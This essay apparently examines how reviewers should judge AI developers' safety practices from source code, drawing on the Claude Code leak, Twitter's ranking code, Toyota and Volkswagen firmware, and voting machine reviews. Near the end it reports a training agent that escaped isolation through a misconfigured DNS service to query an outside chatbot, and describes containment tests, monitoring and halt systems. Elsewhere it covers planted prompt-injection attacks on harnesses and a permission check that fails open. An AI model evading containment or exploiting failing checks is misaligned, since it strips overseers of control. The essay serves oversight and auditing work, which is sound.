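Andy Zhang, a Windsurf engineer, replied that the prompt was "purely for r&d" and that nothing in production used it, including Cascade, the editor's agent. Zhang was in a position to know, and developers often leave experimental material in a program by accident. But he also had an obvious reason to play the prompt down. Willison added the reply to his post but didn't include an independent check, such as a log of what Windsurf sent to its model in ordinary sessions.

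Even if Codeium had used the prompt, it would have been weak evidence of carelessness about safety. The prompt is melodramatic, but it includes instructions to verify the work and not to change more than the user wanted, which several other developers give in plainer language. Someone might fairly object to the tone, or worry about how a model behaves when told that its life depends on the result, but settling that worry would require testing the model.

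### The "author is Elon" label

Twitter published part of the code behind its "For You" page on March 31, 2023. Readers soon found a label called `author_is_elon`, along with others for Democrats, Republicans and "power users". The obvious inference was that Twitter promoted tweets by its owner, Elon Musk. People already suspected this because the newsletter Platformer had reported in February that Musk ordered engineers to build a system to promote only his tweets.

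Capelouto (2023), in *Elon Musk’s tweets get their own category in Twitter’s algorithm*, reported that the company responded the same day in a live broadcast. Haofei Wang, a senior engineering manager, said the label was "only for stats tracking purposes". According to a comment in the code, the figures helped Twitter avoid shipping changes that harmed one group more than others. *Twitter posts the code it claims determines which tweets people see* (2023) noted that names such as `DDGStatsElonFeature` seemed to support this, but that the available code might not be enough to confirm it.

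Messing (2023), in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, found that the code sent the figures about Musk to Twitter's platform for experiments. So the label doesn't appear to have raised a tweet's rank directly. But Twitter had historically used that platform to decide which changes to release, so engineers might have dropped a change that made Musk's tweets do worse. Messing adds that anyone running a special boost for Musk would want exactly these measurements. Wang's answer about the label was probably accurate, but these possibilities make it less reassuring.

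Outsiders couldn't tell from the published code whether Twitter boosted Musk's tweets, because the model weights, important parameters and data were missing. A former engineer estimated that Twitter had published about a fifth of the algorithm, according to a second-hand account in Fortune's *Elon Musk fulfills Twitter code and blue check promises but only partly* (2023). Messing thought outsiders would probably need to audit the running system, but Twitter had just raised the price of the necessary data to $500,000 a year.

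Musk said in the broadcast that he hadn't known about the label with his name. He objected to the party labels and ordered their removal. Twitter then updated the public repository to remove the code that collected these statistics. The deletion doesn't show that the company stopped collecting them, and a reviewer who looked only at the latest version would not have known the labels had existed.

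The age of the labels is also uncertain. In TweakTown's *Elon Musk comments on his name being hardcoded into Twitter's algorithm*, the engineer Brian Wichers says the categories were about ten years old. This is hard to believe of the Musk label, since Musk bought the company only in October 2022. Capelouto reports, more plausibly, that executives described only the party labels as old.

### Corrections to the eleven-harness study

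Better access to source code doesn't prevent misreadings. Barbaste and colleagues had public source code for seven of the eight systems in the April 2026 edition of their study, but they still had to correct that edition in July.

One correction concerned the rules that decide which commands Codex may run. The April edition printed them in TOML, a format for storing settings, but Codex had always used Starlark, a programming language. Opening one of the rule files would have shown this. A program can compute values that a settings file can only list, so a reviewer who trusted the April edition might have looked for a fixed list of rules and missed the logic that produced it.

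In the April edition, the researchers also overlooked OpenClaw's Active Memory plugin, which runs a separate agent to search the assistant's memory just before each main reply. They acknowledge that the plugin was already in the release they had audited. The oversight is understandable in a large program with many plugins, but it shows that failing to find a feature is weak evidence that the feature is absent.

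The third correction was to Barbaste and colleagues' inference that larger systems tend to have more sandboxing. In April, the two largest systems in their study, Codex (621,000 lines of code) and Gemini CLI (568,000), were also the only two with sandboxes for several operating systems. Two matching cases in a sample of eight could easily be a coincidence, and the pattern failed once the researchers added Hermes and OpenCode, which are large but have no such sandbox.

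Other differences between the editions come from changes in the products. The April edition contrasted Claude Code, which had an approval classifier, with Codex, which did not. Codex then added Guardian, so the contrast was correct in April but is now out of date. The researchers could tell errors from changes because they had recorded exact versions and kept the April copies, not just notes.

### Five recurring errors

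The same few errors account for most of these misreadings, and each has a fairly cheap check.

- *Treating unused code as if it ran.* The Windsurf prompt was in the program, but apparently nothing in production used it. Undercover mode ran for employees and not for customers, so the reviewer has to ask who runs the code as well as whether it runs. The check is to find what calls it, then look for it in the build that those people receive.

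- *Trusting a suggestive name.* "Undercover", `is_negative` and `author_is_elon` all sound like accusations. Fortune's *Elon Musk open source Twitter algorithm gets cheers, jeers, confusion* (2023) describes how people seized on `author_is_republican`, although the code didn't indicate how Twitter used it. Names mislead most when readers don't check which part of the product they belong to. Some readers claimed that Twitter was demoting tweets about Ukraine, but Messing traced the code to Spaces, Twitter's live audio feature. Others announced that they had found the ranking parameters for the timeline, and had in fact found settings for a search library. It helps to replace the name with something neutral, such as "function 12", and see how much of the claim survives.

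- *Taking absence as proof.* Barbaste and colleagues missed a plugin that was there. The analyst who found a stub in Claude Code missed a working classifier in another file, and a search of Grok 4's prompt for "Musk" would have missed behaviour that users could reproduce. Before reporting that something is missing, the reviewer should search for a comparable feature that is known to be present. If the search misses that too, it proves nothing.

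- *Relying on a stale version.* The misreading of `author_is_elon` was still circulating in September 2024, eighteen months after the release. A note preserved by Birdwatch Archive (2024), which collects the corrections that users attach to posts on X, as Twitter is now called, pointed out that the label only collected metrics. It also warned that the published code was a snapshot and might no longer match what X was running, so it couldn't vouch for the ranking in 2024 either. X published newer code in 2026, but researchers quoted in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) thought that it still revealed too little to explain how the platform works.

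- *Judging the exposed developer more harshly.* Some of Anthropic's defenders argued, according to WaveSpeed, that every company has odd internal tools and that Anthropic's had simply become visible. This doesn't answer the maintainers' complaint, but it is a good objection to comparisons. OpenAI's engineers know that outsiders will read the Codex repository, and can keep staff-only features and frank comments out of it. Anthropic's engineers had no such warning. A reviewer comparing the two companies should therefore set aside anything that only a leak could have revealed, though it can still count in a review of Anthropic alone.

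## What source code reviews of cars and voting machines showed

Long before coding agents existed, people reviewed source code to judge how careful its developer had been. Some had advantages that readers of the Claude Code leak lacked, such as access to the company's engineers, more than a year to work, and a finished product to test. Even so, two teams that reviewed the same Toyota code reached very different conclusions about the company.

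### Toyota's throttle software

In the 2002 Camry, Toyota replaced the mechanical link between the accelerator pedal and the throttle with sensors, a motor and software. After drivers reported Toyotas speeding up on their own, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, asked NASA in 2010 whether the electronics could be the cause.

NASA's engineers had from mid-April to mid-August to review Toyota's source code. They read it on Toyota's computers, in offices that Toyota controlled, and agreed not to take it away, according to *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation*, the software appendix to NASA's findings. They sent Toyota more than 100 requests for information, and Toyota flew in specialists to answer them. The engineers ran several static analysers over the code and used model checking, which explores every possible execution of a simplified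 model, on the parts most likely to open the throttle by mistake.

NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) reports that the team examined more than 280,000 lines of code and tested six cars bought from owners who had complained. The team found no way for the software to open the throttle far enough to explain the worst reports. NASA added that failing to find proof of such a fault "does not mean it could not occur". Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood was less careful. Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a critic of NHTSA, quotes him as saying "The verdict is in" and that there was no electronic cause.

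Michael Barr, an embedded software consultant, saw Toyota's source code because people suing the company hired him. In *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (Barr, 2013), he writes that he led a team of seven engineers from January 2012. According to his trial slides, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, the team spent about 18 months with the code in a secure room in Maryland. Barr testified in Bookout v. Toyota, an Oklahoma case about a fatal crash in 2007.

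The two teams differed on several basic facts about the 2005 Camry:

| Question | NASA | Barr |
|---|---|---|
| How full could the stack get? | 41%, by Toyota's estimate | 94%, before counting recursion |
| Did critical variables have backup copies? | Yes, for throttle control | Not for the throttle command |
| Did the main processor's memory correct errors? | Toyota said yes, according to Barr | No |
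| Did the team read the monitor chip's code? | No | Yes |
| How many breaches of MISRA-C, the motor industry's coding rules? | Over 7,000, for some of the rules | Over 80,000, for the full set |

The stack is the memory a program uses to keep track of unfinished functions, and if it overflows, it can overwrite other data. Toyota's tool estimated that the program would use at most 1,688 of the 4,096 bytes available. NASA pointed out that the tool couldn't account for recursion (functions that call themselves, directly or through others), which this code contained. NASA didn't provide its own estimate. Barr found that Toyota had also left out about 350 functions and the operating system's own use of the stack.

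In Barr's theory, the crash began with a memory error. The main processor ran 24 tasks, and a single changed bit could stop one of them. One task, which he called Task X, read the accelerator pedal and contained most of the fail-safes. When Task X stopped in a vehicle test, the throttle stayed stuck for 30 seconds and no fail-safe acted.

The inference from that test to the crash is the weak point in Barr's argument. His own slides show that if the driver pressed the brake after Task X stopped, the monitor chip would cut the throttle. His theory therefore requires that the driver was already touching the brake when Task X stopped and never fully released it. But a driver who is braking has normally taken her foot off the accelerator, so something else must have opened the throttle. Barr answered that one memory error could both stop the task and change the throttle command. That is possible,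 but he had no record from the car that it happened, and he acknowledged that he could not identify the defect with certainty. He blamed this partly on Toyota's software, which kept no evidence of such faults after a restart.

Koopman (2014), who also testified against Toyota, notes that 150 feet of skid marks implied the throttle was open during braking, but the marks can't show what opened it.

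The jury found against Toyota on October 24, 2013 (Dunn, 2013, *Toyota's killer firmware*). Engineers who read the transcript were divided. Raftery (2013), in *Automobile Safety-Critical Kit (Bookout v. Toyota Motor transcript)*, thought Barr had made a very convincing case that the code and Toyota's review procedures were poor. Ladkin (2013), writing on the same mailing list, had read part of the testimony and still had no clear idea what the inspection had found. NHTSA later rejected Barr's theories because they were unproven and concerned a different vehicle from the one in a new petition, according to Safety Research & Strategies' *NHTSA Denies Toyota Unintended Acceleration Defect Petition*.

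The two reviews disagree less about cause than the publicity suggested, because they answered different questions. NASA asked whether electronics were a likely cause of the reports across many cars and said it had found no proof that they were. Barr had to say whether software more likely than not caused one crash. Their incentives also differed, since Toyota hosted NASA's team and gave it information, while Toyota's opponents paid Barr's team.

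The reviews disagree far more about how Toyota made its software. One of NASA's analysers gave 418 warnings, or 1.41 per thousand lines, and NASA wrote that a figure near or below one generally indicates "a well-managed software development process". That inference is weak because the figure falls to 0.74 if comments and blank lines are counted, and another analyser gave more than five times as many warnings on the same code. The same appendix also lists frequent breaches of Toyota's own coding rules, including at least 105 missing default branches.

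Barr concluded that Toyota's process was inadequate, and his best evidence came from outside the code, as claims about practice require. A Toyota witness testified that the company never received the monitor chip's source code from its supplier and did not review that software's design. Barr also reported that Toyota had no bug-tracking system, which he could not have learned from reading the program. His slide on Toyota's "defective safety culture" cites a document from the company's files.

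Outsiders could not fully check NASA's review or Barr's. Safety Research & Strategies complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to work out how NASA reached its conclusions. Barr's team worked under confidentiality agreements, and he could publish only redacted slides. A reviewer of an open harness such as Codex has much less access to the company, but any reader can check the lines of code the reviewer cites.

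### Volkswagen's test detection

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of evading emissions rules. Contag, Li and colleagues then analysed the firmware, the compiled software inside the cars' engine controllers, and spent a year working out how it did this. *How They Did It* presents their findings.

*Researchers find computer code that Volkswagen used to cheat emissions tests* (2017) describes code that detected an emissions test from the car's behaviour. The code switched on the full emission controls during the test and switched them off afterwards. Without them, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. A version released for the Passat in December 2014 also checked the angle of the steering wheel, which helps identify a test because a car on rollers does not turn corners.

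The researchers' tool, CurveDiff, successfully analysed 924 firmware images. *How They Did It* reports that 406 contained a defeat device, the legal term for such code, but only 333 had at least one active profile. The code was apparently switched off in the other 73. According to UC San Diego, where several of the researchers worked, Bosch made the controller that both Volkswagen and Fiat Chrysler used, and carmakers enabled the code by entering parameters. The parameters are therefore better evidence against a carmaker than the code, just as the value of a feature flag matters more than the branch it controls.

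The code's logic comes unusually close to proving intent, because it is hard to think of an innocent reason for a car to recognise an emissions test and pollute less only while the test lasts. A summary of the paper *How they did it* (2017) adds that the researchers could trace the devices' development over eight years, which makes an accident very unlikely.

Even so, carmakers accused in earlier cases had defended such code as a lawful way to fix a model's performance, according to *Volkswagen's emissions cheating scandal has a long complicated history* (2017), and they often settled without admitting guilt. An investigator also can't tell from the firmware who asked for the feature, who chose the parameters or which managers knew. That would require design requests, messages between carmaker and supplier, and testimony from the people involved.

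### California's voting machines

In 2007, California's Secretary of State, Debra Bowen, commissioned the University of California to examine voting systems from Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia. Blaze reports in *California voting systems code review now released* that 42 researchers worked on the review over two months. Wagner's *Report on the California top-to-bottom review* describes separate teams for source code, documents, attacks and accessibility.

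The source code teams could explain why a system was weak and how far the weakness went. In *California source code study results*, Rubin (2007) quotes their finding that serious design flaws in Diebold's software had "led directly to specific vulnerabilities". The Hart team concluded that many attacks would be extremely hard to detect and correct. Without the code, an attack team can show that one attack succeeds but would have trouble establishing either point.

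The attack teams, known as red teams, showed that the weaknesses were more than theoretical by compromising the security of all three systems. *Overview of Red Team Reports* states that their tests assumed none of the protective procedures that vendors or counties might have adopted.

*Documentation Assessment of the Diebold Voting System* (Hoke and Kettyle, 2007) evaluated the documents that Diebold supplied. Such a review can establish whether election officials have the instructions they need to run a system safely, which neither the code nor a successful attack would show.

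The vendors objected. Hart InterCivic (2007) replied that the red team had unrestricted laboratory access to source code and technical documents, and that election security also depends on people and procedures. This is a fair point about how likely an attack is, since locked storage, for example, may keep an attacker away from a machine. But it is a weaker response to the source code team, because officials can't correct an attack they don't notice.

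The Brad Blog's *Report from Public Hearing on Debra Bowen's 'Top-To-Bottom Review' of Voting Systems*, a partisan account, says Sequoia's solution was for California to buy its newer systems. Those may well have been better, but that would not have helped a county still using the old one.

Bowen withdrew approval of the three systems and then reapproved them with conditions, according to Government Technology's *California Decertifies Voting Machines, Conditions Applied for Use*. One condition, according to EFF, required officials to take any crashed device out of service and check all its votes by hand. So the state partly accepted Hart's argument about procedures, but made the procedures compulsory.

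In *More on the California Voting Machine Review*, Schneier worried that vendors would cooperate less in future because refusing had not hurt them in the tests. He then added that Bowen had decertified a fourth company's system, ES&S's InkaVote Plus, for failing to comply with the review.

### What carries over to agent harnesses

The time a reviewer needs depends on the claim. California's teams found serious flaws in two months, but NASA could not finish some of its work in four. It did not begin a build that could run the whole Toyota program until mid-July, and had only intermediate results when the study ended. Barr's team had more than four times as long as NASA and still couldn't say for certain what caused one crash. Someone with a week to review a harness can reasonably look for a permission check that fails open, but should not expect to show that no such check exists.

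Reviewers also need to check that the code they read matches the product in use. Contag and colleagues read the firmware itself, and Government Technology lists the exact versions that California tested. NASA compiled its test build from the same files that Toyota used for the car, but it never received the code for the monitor chip. A table showing which components the review covered would have made that omission hard to overlook. A review of Claude Code has a similar gap if it doesn't cover Anthropic's servers.

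Different methods catch different faults. When NASA took apart one accelerator pedal, it found tiny metal growths called tin whiskers, one of which had partly shorted the pedal's two position signals. Reading the source code would not have revealed this. In Volkswagen's cars the problem was in the software, and laboratory tests missed it because the software detected when the cars were being tested. This is a good reason to vary the tasks used to test a harness and make them look like ordinary work.

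The comparison with agents has limits. A reviewer with an engine controller's complete code can in principle work out what it will do with a given input, because all its instructions are in the software. In an agent, a language model makes the main decisions, and its behaviour is not written in the harness. Barr could trace what happened when Task X stopped, but nobody can tell from Claude Code's source which files the model will consider old. The reviewers of cars and voting machines also had the backing of a court or a government, which most people who read agent code lack.

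Agent code also changes much faster. The 2005 Camry's software was still worth reading in 2012 because people were still driving the car. Between the end of March and July 2026, roughly the length of NASA's study, Claude Code went from version 2.1.88 to 2.1.206. An 18-month review would describe a program that few people still ran, so it makes sense to keep the tests and rerun them on each important release.

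## Weighing the evidence and wording a claim about the developer

A review's findings usually support different conclusions about the developer. One file contains a check that engineers added after an outside report, another contains a check that fails open, and there may be no tests to read. Forensic scientists have a similar problem when they testify about DNA or footprints, and their rules for stating how strongly a finding supports a conclusion also work well for code.

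### The likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio is the probability of a finding if a claim is true, divided by its probability if a rival claim is true. For a claim that a developer has a certain practice, the rival claim is that the developer lacks it. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 does neither.

To use the ratio, the reviewer multiplies it by the odds before the finding:

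new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The numbers in this example are invented. A reviewer starts at even odds (1 to 1, or 50%) that a developer tests its permission layer adversarially. The reviewer then finds a check on shell commands with a comment that credits an outside security review. Suppose such a comment appears in the code of 30% of developers who test adversarially and 5% of those who don't. The ratio is 0.30 / 0.05 = 6, so the odds rise to 6 to 1, a probability of 6/7, or about 86%.

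Next, the reviewer notices that the shipped package contains no tests. Packages normally omit them, so their absence is likely whether or not the developer tests adversarially. If tests are missing from 95% of packages by developers who test adversarially and from all packages by those who don't, the ratio is 0.95. The odds fall to 5.7 to 1, or 85%, which lowers the estimate by about one percentage point.

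The result depends heavily on the starting odds. If the reviewer had started at 10% instead of 50%, the same comment would have raised the probability only to 40%. The ratio describes how probable the observations are, not how probable the claim is, as the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026) explains to expert witnesses in England and Wales. Lawyers call confusing the two the prosecutor's fallacy. *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication* (Lund and Iyer, 2022) points out that few texts explain how people should use a ratio that somebody else has given them. A reviewer who calculates one can also state the starting odds, so that a more sceptical reader can redo the calculation.

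The ratio also depends on the rival claim. In the example, the rival was that the developer doesn't test adversarially, and the Forensic Science Regulator warns that a plain denial like this tends to maximise the ratio. A more realistic rival is that the developer never attacks its own checks but fixes whatever outsiders report. If 20% of such developers would have the comment in their code, the ratio is only 1.5 and the probability 60%. The comment would then be good evidence that the developer responds to reports, but poor evidence that it looks for flaws itself.

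### Three findings from one file

Suppose the same file contains two more comments that credit the outside review, each next to a different check. It is tempting to give each comment a ratio of 6 and multiply:

6 × 6 × 6 = 216, or a probability of 99.5%

This would be correct only if the comments were independent. More likely, one engineer wrote all three in an afternoon in response to a single report. Once the reviewer has seen the first comment, the other two are almost equally probable whether or not the developer tests adversarially. If each of those two has a ratio of 1.1, the combined ratio is about 7.3 and the probability is 88%.

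The Regulator calls it double-counting when a reviewer treats several records of one event as separate evidence. The reviewer should ask whether a single event could have produced all the findings. A code comment, a changelog entry and a public advisory may all describe the same fix. The 23 numbered shell checks in the Claude Code snapshot are likewise not 23 separate pieces of evidence about how Anthropic works. Findings from different years and different parts of the product are stronger evidence because one event is less likely to explain them all.

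### When absence counts

In *When does absence of evidence constitute evidence of absence?*, Thompson and Scurich (2018) define negative forensic evidence as the failure to find a trace after looking for it. They think the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", which people often use to dismiss such evidence, is misleading.

In *More on the question 'When does absence of evidence constitute evidence of absence?'*, Taroni, Bozza and colleagues (2019) use likelihood ratios to answer the title question. In their example, a man is accused of attacking a woman who spat several times on his face and T-shirt. Police arrest him 20 minutes later in the same shirt, and a scientist finds only his own DNA on it. The likelihood ratio is the probability that the spitting would have left no recoverable DNA. If that probability is low, the absence of her DNA is strong evidence in his favour.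 If he had changed his shirt immediately after the attack, its absence would be uninformative.

The absence of adversarial tests from a shipped package is weak evidence that the developer didn't run them, because tests may have been left out of the package. Their absence from a public repository that includes the project's other tests is stronger evidence. Suppose a reviewer would find adversarial tests there 80% of the time if the developer ran them. Finding none then has a likelihood ratio of 0.2, which lowers the probability that the developer ran them from 50% to 17%.

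A practice's absence from the code counts as evidence only if the practice would leave a trace and the reviewer could have seen that trace. A developer might hire a company to attack its permission layer and keep the results in a private report. The repository would then look the same as if no one had tested the layer.

Reviewers also tend to overestimate how much they would have seen. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a study in which the security vendor Echo had three leading AI models search the same open-source code. After Echo removed duplicates and false positives, 121 potential issues remained. Of these, 100 were found by only one model, 20 by two, and one by all three. On average, each model found about 39% of the 121 issues, and that share would be smaller if the list included issues all three had missed. A clean scan by one model is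 therefore weak evidence that the code is sound.

Under the Regulator's guidance, an expert can state as a fact that a search found nothing, but not necessarily that there was nothing to find. Likewise, a reviewer can write that a search for adversarial tests found none, as long as the report describes the search. If nobody has searched, or nobody could, the lack of findings isn't negative evidence, and the coverage table should record the result as unknown.

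### Comparing open and closed developers

Customers usually want to know which of two products is safer, but outsiders can see much more of some products than of others. In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for ten security mechanisms in each of 40 coding harnesses. Three language models and two researchers independently rated every case from code, documentation and command-line materials. In the final ratings, 53.1% of closed-source cases were unresolved, compared with 15.9% of open-source cases. Every closed-source case involving filters against prompt injection was unresolved.

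Zhu and colleagues kept "unknown" separate from "absent". If they had merged the two, closed-source developers would have seemed to lack many controls that they may well have. (Their grouping also shows how blurred the line between open and closed can be. They put Claude Code in the open-source group, using a copy recovered from the source map.)

Open code also exposes more faults, at least in some comparisons. Schryen (2009), in *Security of Open Source and Closed Source Software*, examined 17 software packages and found that flaws were disclosed more often in open-source software in half the cases. The other cases showed no difference, and the severity of the flaws did not differ significantly. The study long predates coding agents, and AI models have since made open code much easier to search, so the effect may be larger now.

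Medicine has the same problem. *Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury*, a review of studies of blood clots, found a prevalence of 5.5% where doctors tested patients only for clinical reasons and 20.7% where patients had an ultrasound scan twice a week. Some of that gap may reflect differences between the patients, but a ranking by recorded clots would probably have put the hospital that checked most often last.

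Closed code can also be more revealing than open code, because developers who expect readers can write comments with them in mind. A comment crediting an outside review is easy to add. In a public repository, perhaps 15% of developers who don't test adversarially would have one, compared with the 5% in the earlier example. The likelihood ratio would then fall from 6 to 2, making the comment weaker evidence than it would be in leaked code.

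A defender of open code can reply that public scrutiny also gives developers a reason to improve. A check that an engineer wrote partly for show still blocks the command, so the motive matters for claims about intent but not for claims about the product. Hospitals provide some evidence that scrutiny leads to improvement. *Beyond the operating room*, a review of infections after bowel surgery, reports that better audits find more infections but that surveillance can also reduce them by giving staff feedback. Two studies found a small fall in infections with longer surveillance, and a third found no association. The benefit was clearest after the fifth year, so a newly opened harness might look worse for a while before it gets better.

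Scrutiny can also make a developer close its code. In April 2026, Pumfleet wrote in *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why* that the scheduling company was closing its code because of AI-driven security threats. The website It's FOSS replied that this only reduces the number of people looking for flaws, and that outside researchers found Heartbleed and Log4Shell, two of the best-known flaws in open-source software, because they could audit the code. It's FOSS has the better long-run argument, but Cal.com's worry is reasonable for a small company that can't fix flaws as fast as outsiders' AI models find them. It's FOSS also noted that Cal.com had already rewritten its login and data-handling systems in production, so the public code was already a poor guide to the service.

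Running the products under the same conditions avoids much of this difficulty. Zhu and colleagues tested six harnesses with the same model in each. Codex and Claude Code both have a setting that restricts which files the agent can change. Turning it on cut the success rate of planted attacks from 100% to zero in Codex, but left it at 97.5% in Claude Code. A reviewer who only counted mechanisms would have scored the two products equally. The result applies to the particular settings and attacks the researchers chose. They didn't run any of the products they had classed as closed-source, so the test doesn't fill the gap in the ratings.

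### Choosing the words

The Regulator provides a scale for putting likelihood ratios into words. The last column below adds the probability that would follow from even odds.

| Likelihood ratio | How much more probable the observations are if the claim is true | Probability from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | No more probable | 50–75% |
| 3–10 | Slightly more probable | 75–91% |
| 10–100 | More probable | 91–99% |
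| 100–1,000 | Much more probable | 99–99.9% |
| 1,000–10,000 | Very much more probable | Over 99.9% |

On this scale, a comment with a ratio of 6 is only "slightly more probable" if the developer tests adversarially. This sounds far weaker than 86%, but the weaker wording is better for a published claim because nobody has data on how often careful and careless developers leave such comments. The Regulator requires experts who rely on experience alone to say so and to warn that other experts may disagree. Readers shouldn't convert the words back into a number. So a reviewer can use rough ratios privately to check an argument, then publish the words and the reasons. The report should include the whole scale, because its terms differ from those in ISO's international standard, *Forensic sciences — Part 4* (2025).

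The phrase "consistent with" can mislead. A missing sandbox is consistent with carelessness, but also with Pi's argument that users should run the whole agent in a container. The Regulator advises against the phrase when only one side's account is available, because the findings may fit the other side's account just as well.

Forensic scientists also separate levels of claim. An expert may be able to state that a fibre came from a particular jumper, or that someone wearing it probably climbed through a window, but must leave the court to decide criminal liability. The Regulator advises that "apologetic silence is preferable to giving misleading answers" on questions beyond the science. A code reviewer is in much the same position when asked about a developer's intent.

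The table applies this to one finding in the developer's favour and one against it, which is the fault in the invented `decide` function. Both sentences about the product assume that the reviewer has run the product.

| Level | A comment credits a shell check to an outside review | The permission function allows an action when the classifier times out |
|---|---|---|
| Code | "Version 3.2 contains a shell check that a comment credits to an outside review." | "In version 3.2, `decide` returns 'allow' if the classifier times out in auto mode." |
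| Product | "Version 3.2 blocked the command from that review in all ten test runs." | "With the classifier unreachable, version 3.2 deleted the test files in all ten runs in auto mode." |
| Practice | "The developer appears to have changed its checks at least once after an outside review." | "Whatever testing the developer did before this release did not stop the fault from shipping." |
| Intent | "This finding does not establish why the developer made the change." | "This finding does not establish whether the developer knew about the fault." |

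A reviewer who had found the second fault might be tempted to write:

> The company lets its agent delete files without any safety check, which shows how little it cares about its users.

The first half leaves out the conditions, since the fault affects only auto mode, and only when the classifier fails. "Without any safety check" is also wrong, because the user's own denials still apply. The second half is a claim about intent with no evidence behind it. A repaired version is longer and duller:

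> In auto mode, version 3.2 allows an action if its approval classifier does not return a result within ten seconds, unless one of the user's rules denies that action. In ten test runs on November 4, 2026, with the classifier unreachable, the agent deleted the test files every time. The developer confirmed the fault and fixed it in version 3.3.

This is still a serious criticism. It's also more useful to a customer, who can check which version and mode their staff use.

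### What the report should contain

ISO's *Forensic sciences — Part 5* (2025) aims for reports that are accurate, clear, transparent, complete, unambiguous and impartial. Nobody would disagree, but a reviewer needs something more specific. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, set out what an auditor with confidential access should report, and most of it also suits an outsider working from code. A sound report would include:

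1. *Version and date.* It identifies the exact copy and where it came from, and dates every test.
2. *Coverage.* It includes the coverage table and explains each gap, such as lack of time or refusal of access. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which someone judges a whole system or company from one component.
3. *Method.* Another reviewer should be able to repeat the work, including the searches that found nothing.
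4. *Alternative explanations.* It lists the rival claims that the reviewer considered, with the evidence that would decide between them.
5. *The developer's reply.*
6. *Disclosure.* It records when the reviewer reported each flaw and whether the developer has fixed it.
7. *An expiry date.*

The developer should see the draft findings before publication. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors and add missing context, but not control the conclusions. They would also record companies' objections where appropriate, so that readers can see how the auditor dealt with them. Such a review would have caught several of the misreadings of the Claude Code leak.

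Some developers won't reply, and a reviewer should not treat their silence as an admission. The reviewer should follow the Regulator's procedure for suspects who answer "no comment". The expert proposes a reasonable alternative explanation on the suspect's behalf, states that the suspect didn't provide it, and offers to reconsider if given a different one.

Private disclosure of flaws has become more controversial. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026) argues that confidentiality matters much less now that attackers can find the same flaws with their own models. Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for the programming language Go, thinks the bottleneck is now determining which reported flaws are real. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quotes a programmer whose agents found an unpatched flaw given only a rough idea of it.

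Echo's results help to reconcile these accounts, which seem to favour opposite policies. If models searching the same code mostly find different issues, an attacker's model may well miss a particular flaw until somebody hints at where to look. Confidentiality is therefore still useful, and the reviewer should avoid even a vague public mention, such as a post about "a serious problem in the permission layer", until a fix is available. Valsorda's point about the bottleneck is a good reason to send the developer a working demonstration rather than a list of suspicions. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's plan for handling flaws found by AI lets the maintainers of the affected software decide who learns of them first.

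The report needs an expiry date because its conclusions can go out of date within weeks. Brundage and colleagues recommend that each conclusion specify the conditions it depends on and lapse when those conditions no longer hold. For a harness, these include the version, the model, the permission mode and any settings an administrator has imposed. A claim that the current product has a particular check could reasonably lapse at the next release that changes the permission code, or after three months if the reviewer can't tell which releases change that code. Rerunning the tests would renew it. A claim about what one dated version contained doesn't need an expiry date, so it's safer to write "version 2.1.88 contained this check" than "Claude Code contains this check".

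## What access beyond the code adds

OpenAI publishes the Codex harness, so anyone can read how it asks for permission and what its sandbox blocks. The code reveals much less about how OpenAI tests its models, monitors them in use, responds when something goes wrong and decides what to release. A reviewer needs internal documents, records or conversations with staff to learn about those practices.

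### Practices that leave little trace

| Practice | Possible trace in harness code | Evidence a reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluations | A comment that quotes a test result | The test design and all the results, including failures |
| Internal monitoring | Code that sends records to a server | Which records somebody reviews, and how soon |
| Incident response | A fix with a comment | A dated timeline from detection to repair |
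| Release decisions | A version number and a date | The advice, the decision and any dissent |
| Staff authority to stop a run | Usually none | A list of who may order a stop, and a record of past stops |

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, covers most of these practices. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on it, describes three stages. During research, OpenAI trains models without internet access and relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Employees then use the model in their own work, where it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. The third stage is release to customers. A model must pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next.

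OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central halt system that connects every research job in which a model generates output, and stops that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It acts on the servers that run the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. If Control Room itself goes down, the models' output stops. Nobody could infer any of this from the Codex repository, which contains the program that customers run.

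The same is true of OpenAI's containment tests, in which groups of its strongest models keep trying to reach the internet or break out of their isolation. The tests don't catch everything. On September 20, an agent in training used a badly configured DNS service (which translates internet names into addresses) to question an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job stopped only after two and a half hours.

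The 35 seconds are counted from the decision to intervene, so they exclude the part that took longest in September. That delay also seems inconsistent with an earlier policy. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported in August that OpenAI would halt a flagged process if staff couldn't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false. The rule may not have applied to this kind of alert, or may not yet have been in force. A reviewer would need the incident record to find out, and would not have known to check without the published timeline.

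Safety cases are structured, evidence-based arguments that an activity is safe enough to continue. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them an "aspirational north star" and offered initial guidelines. This is evidence that OpenAI is working towards safety cases, but not that each training run already has a rigorous one.

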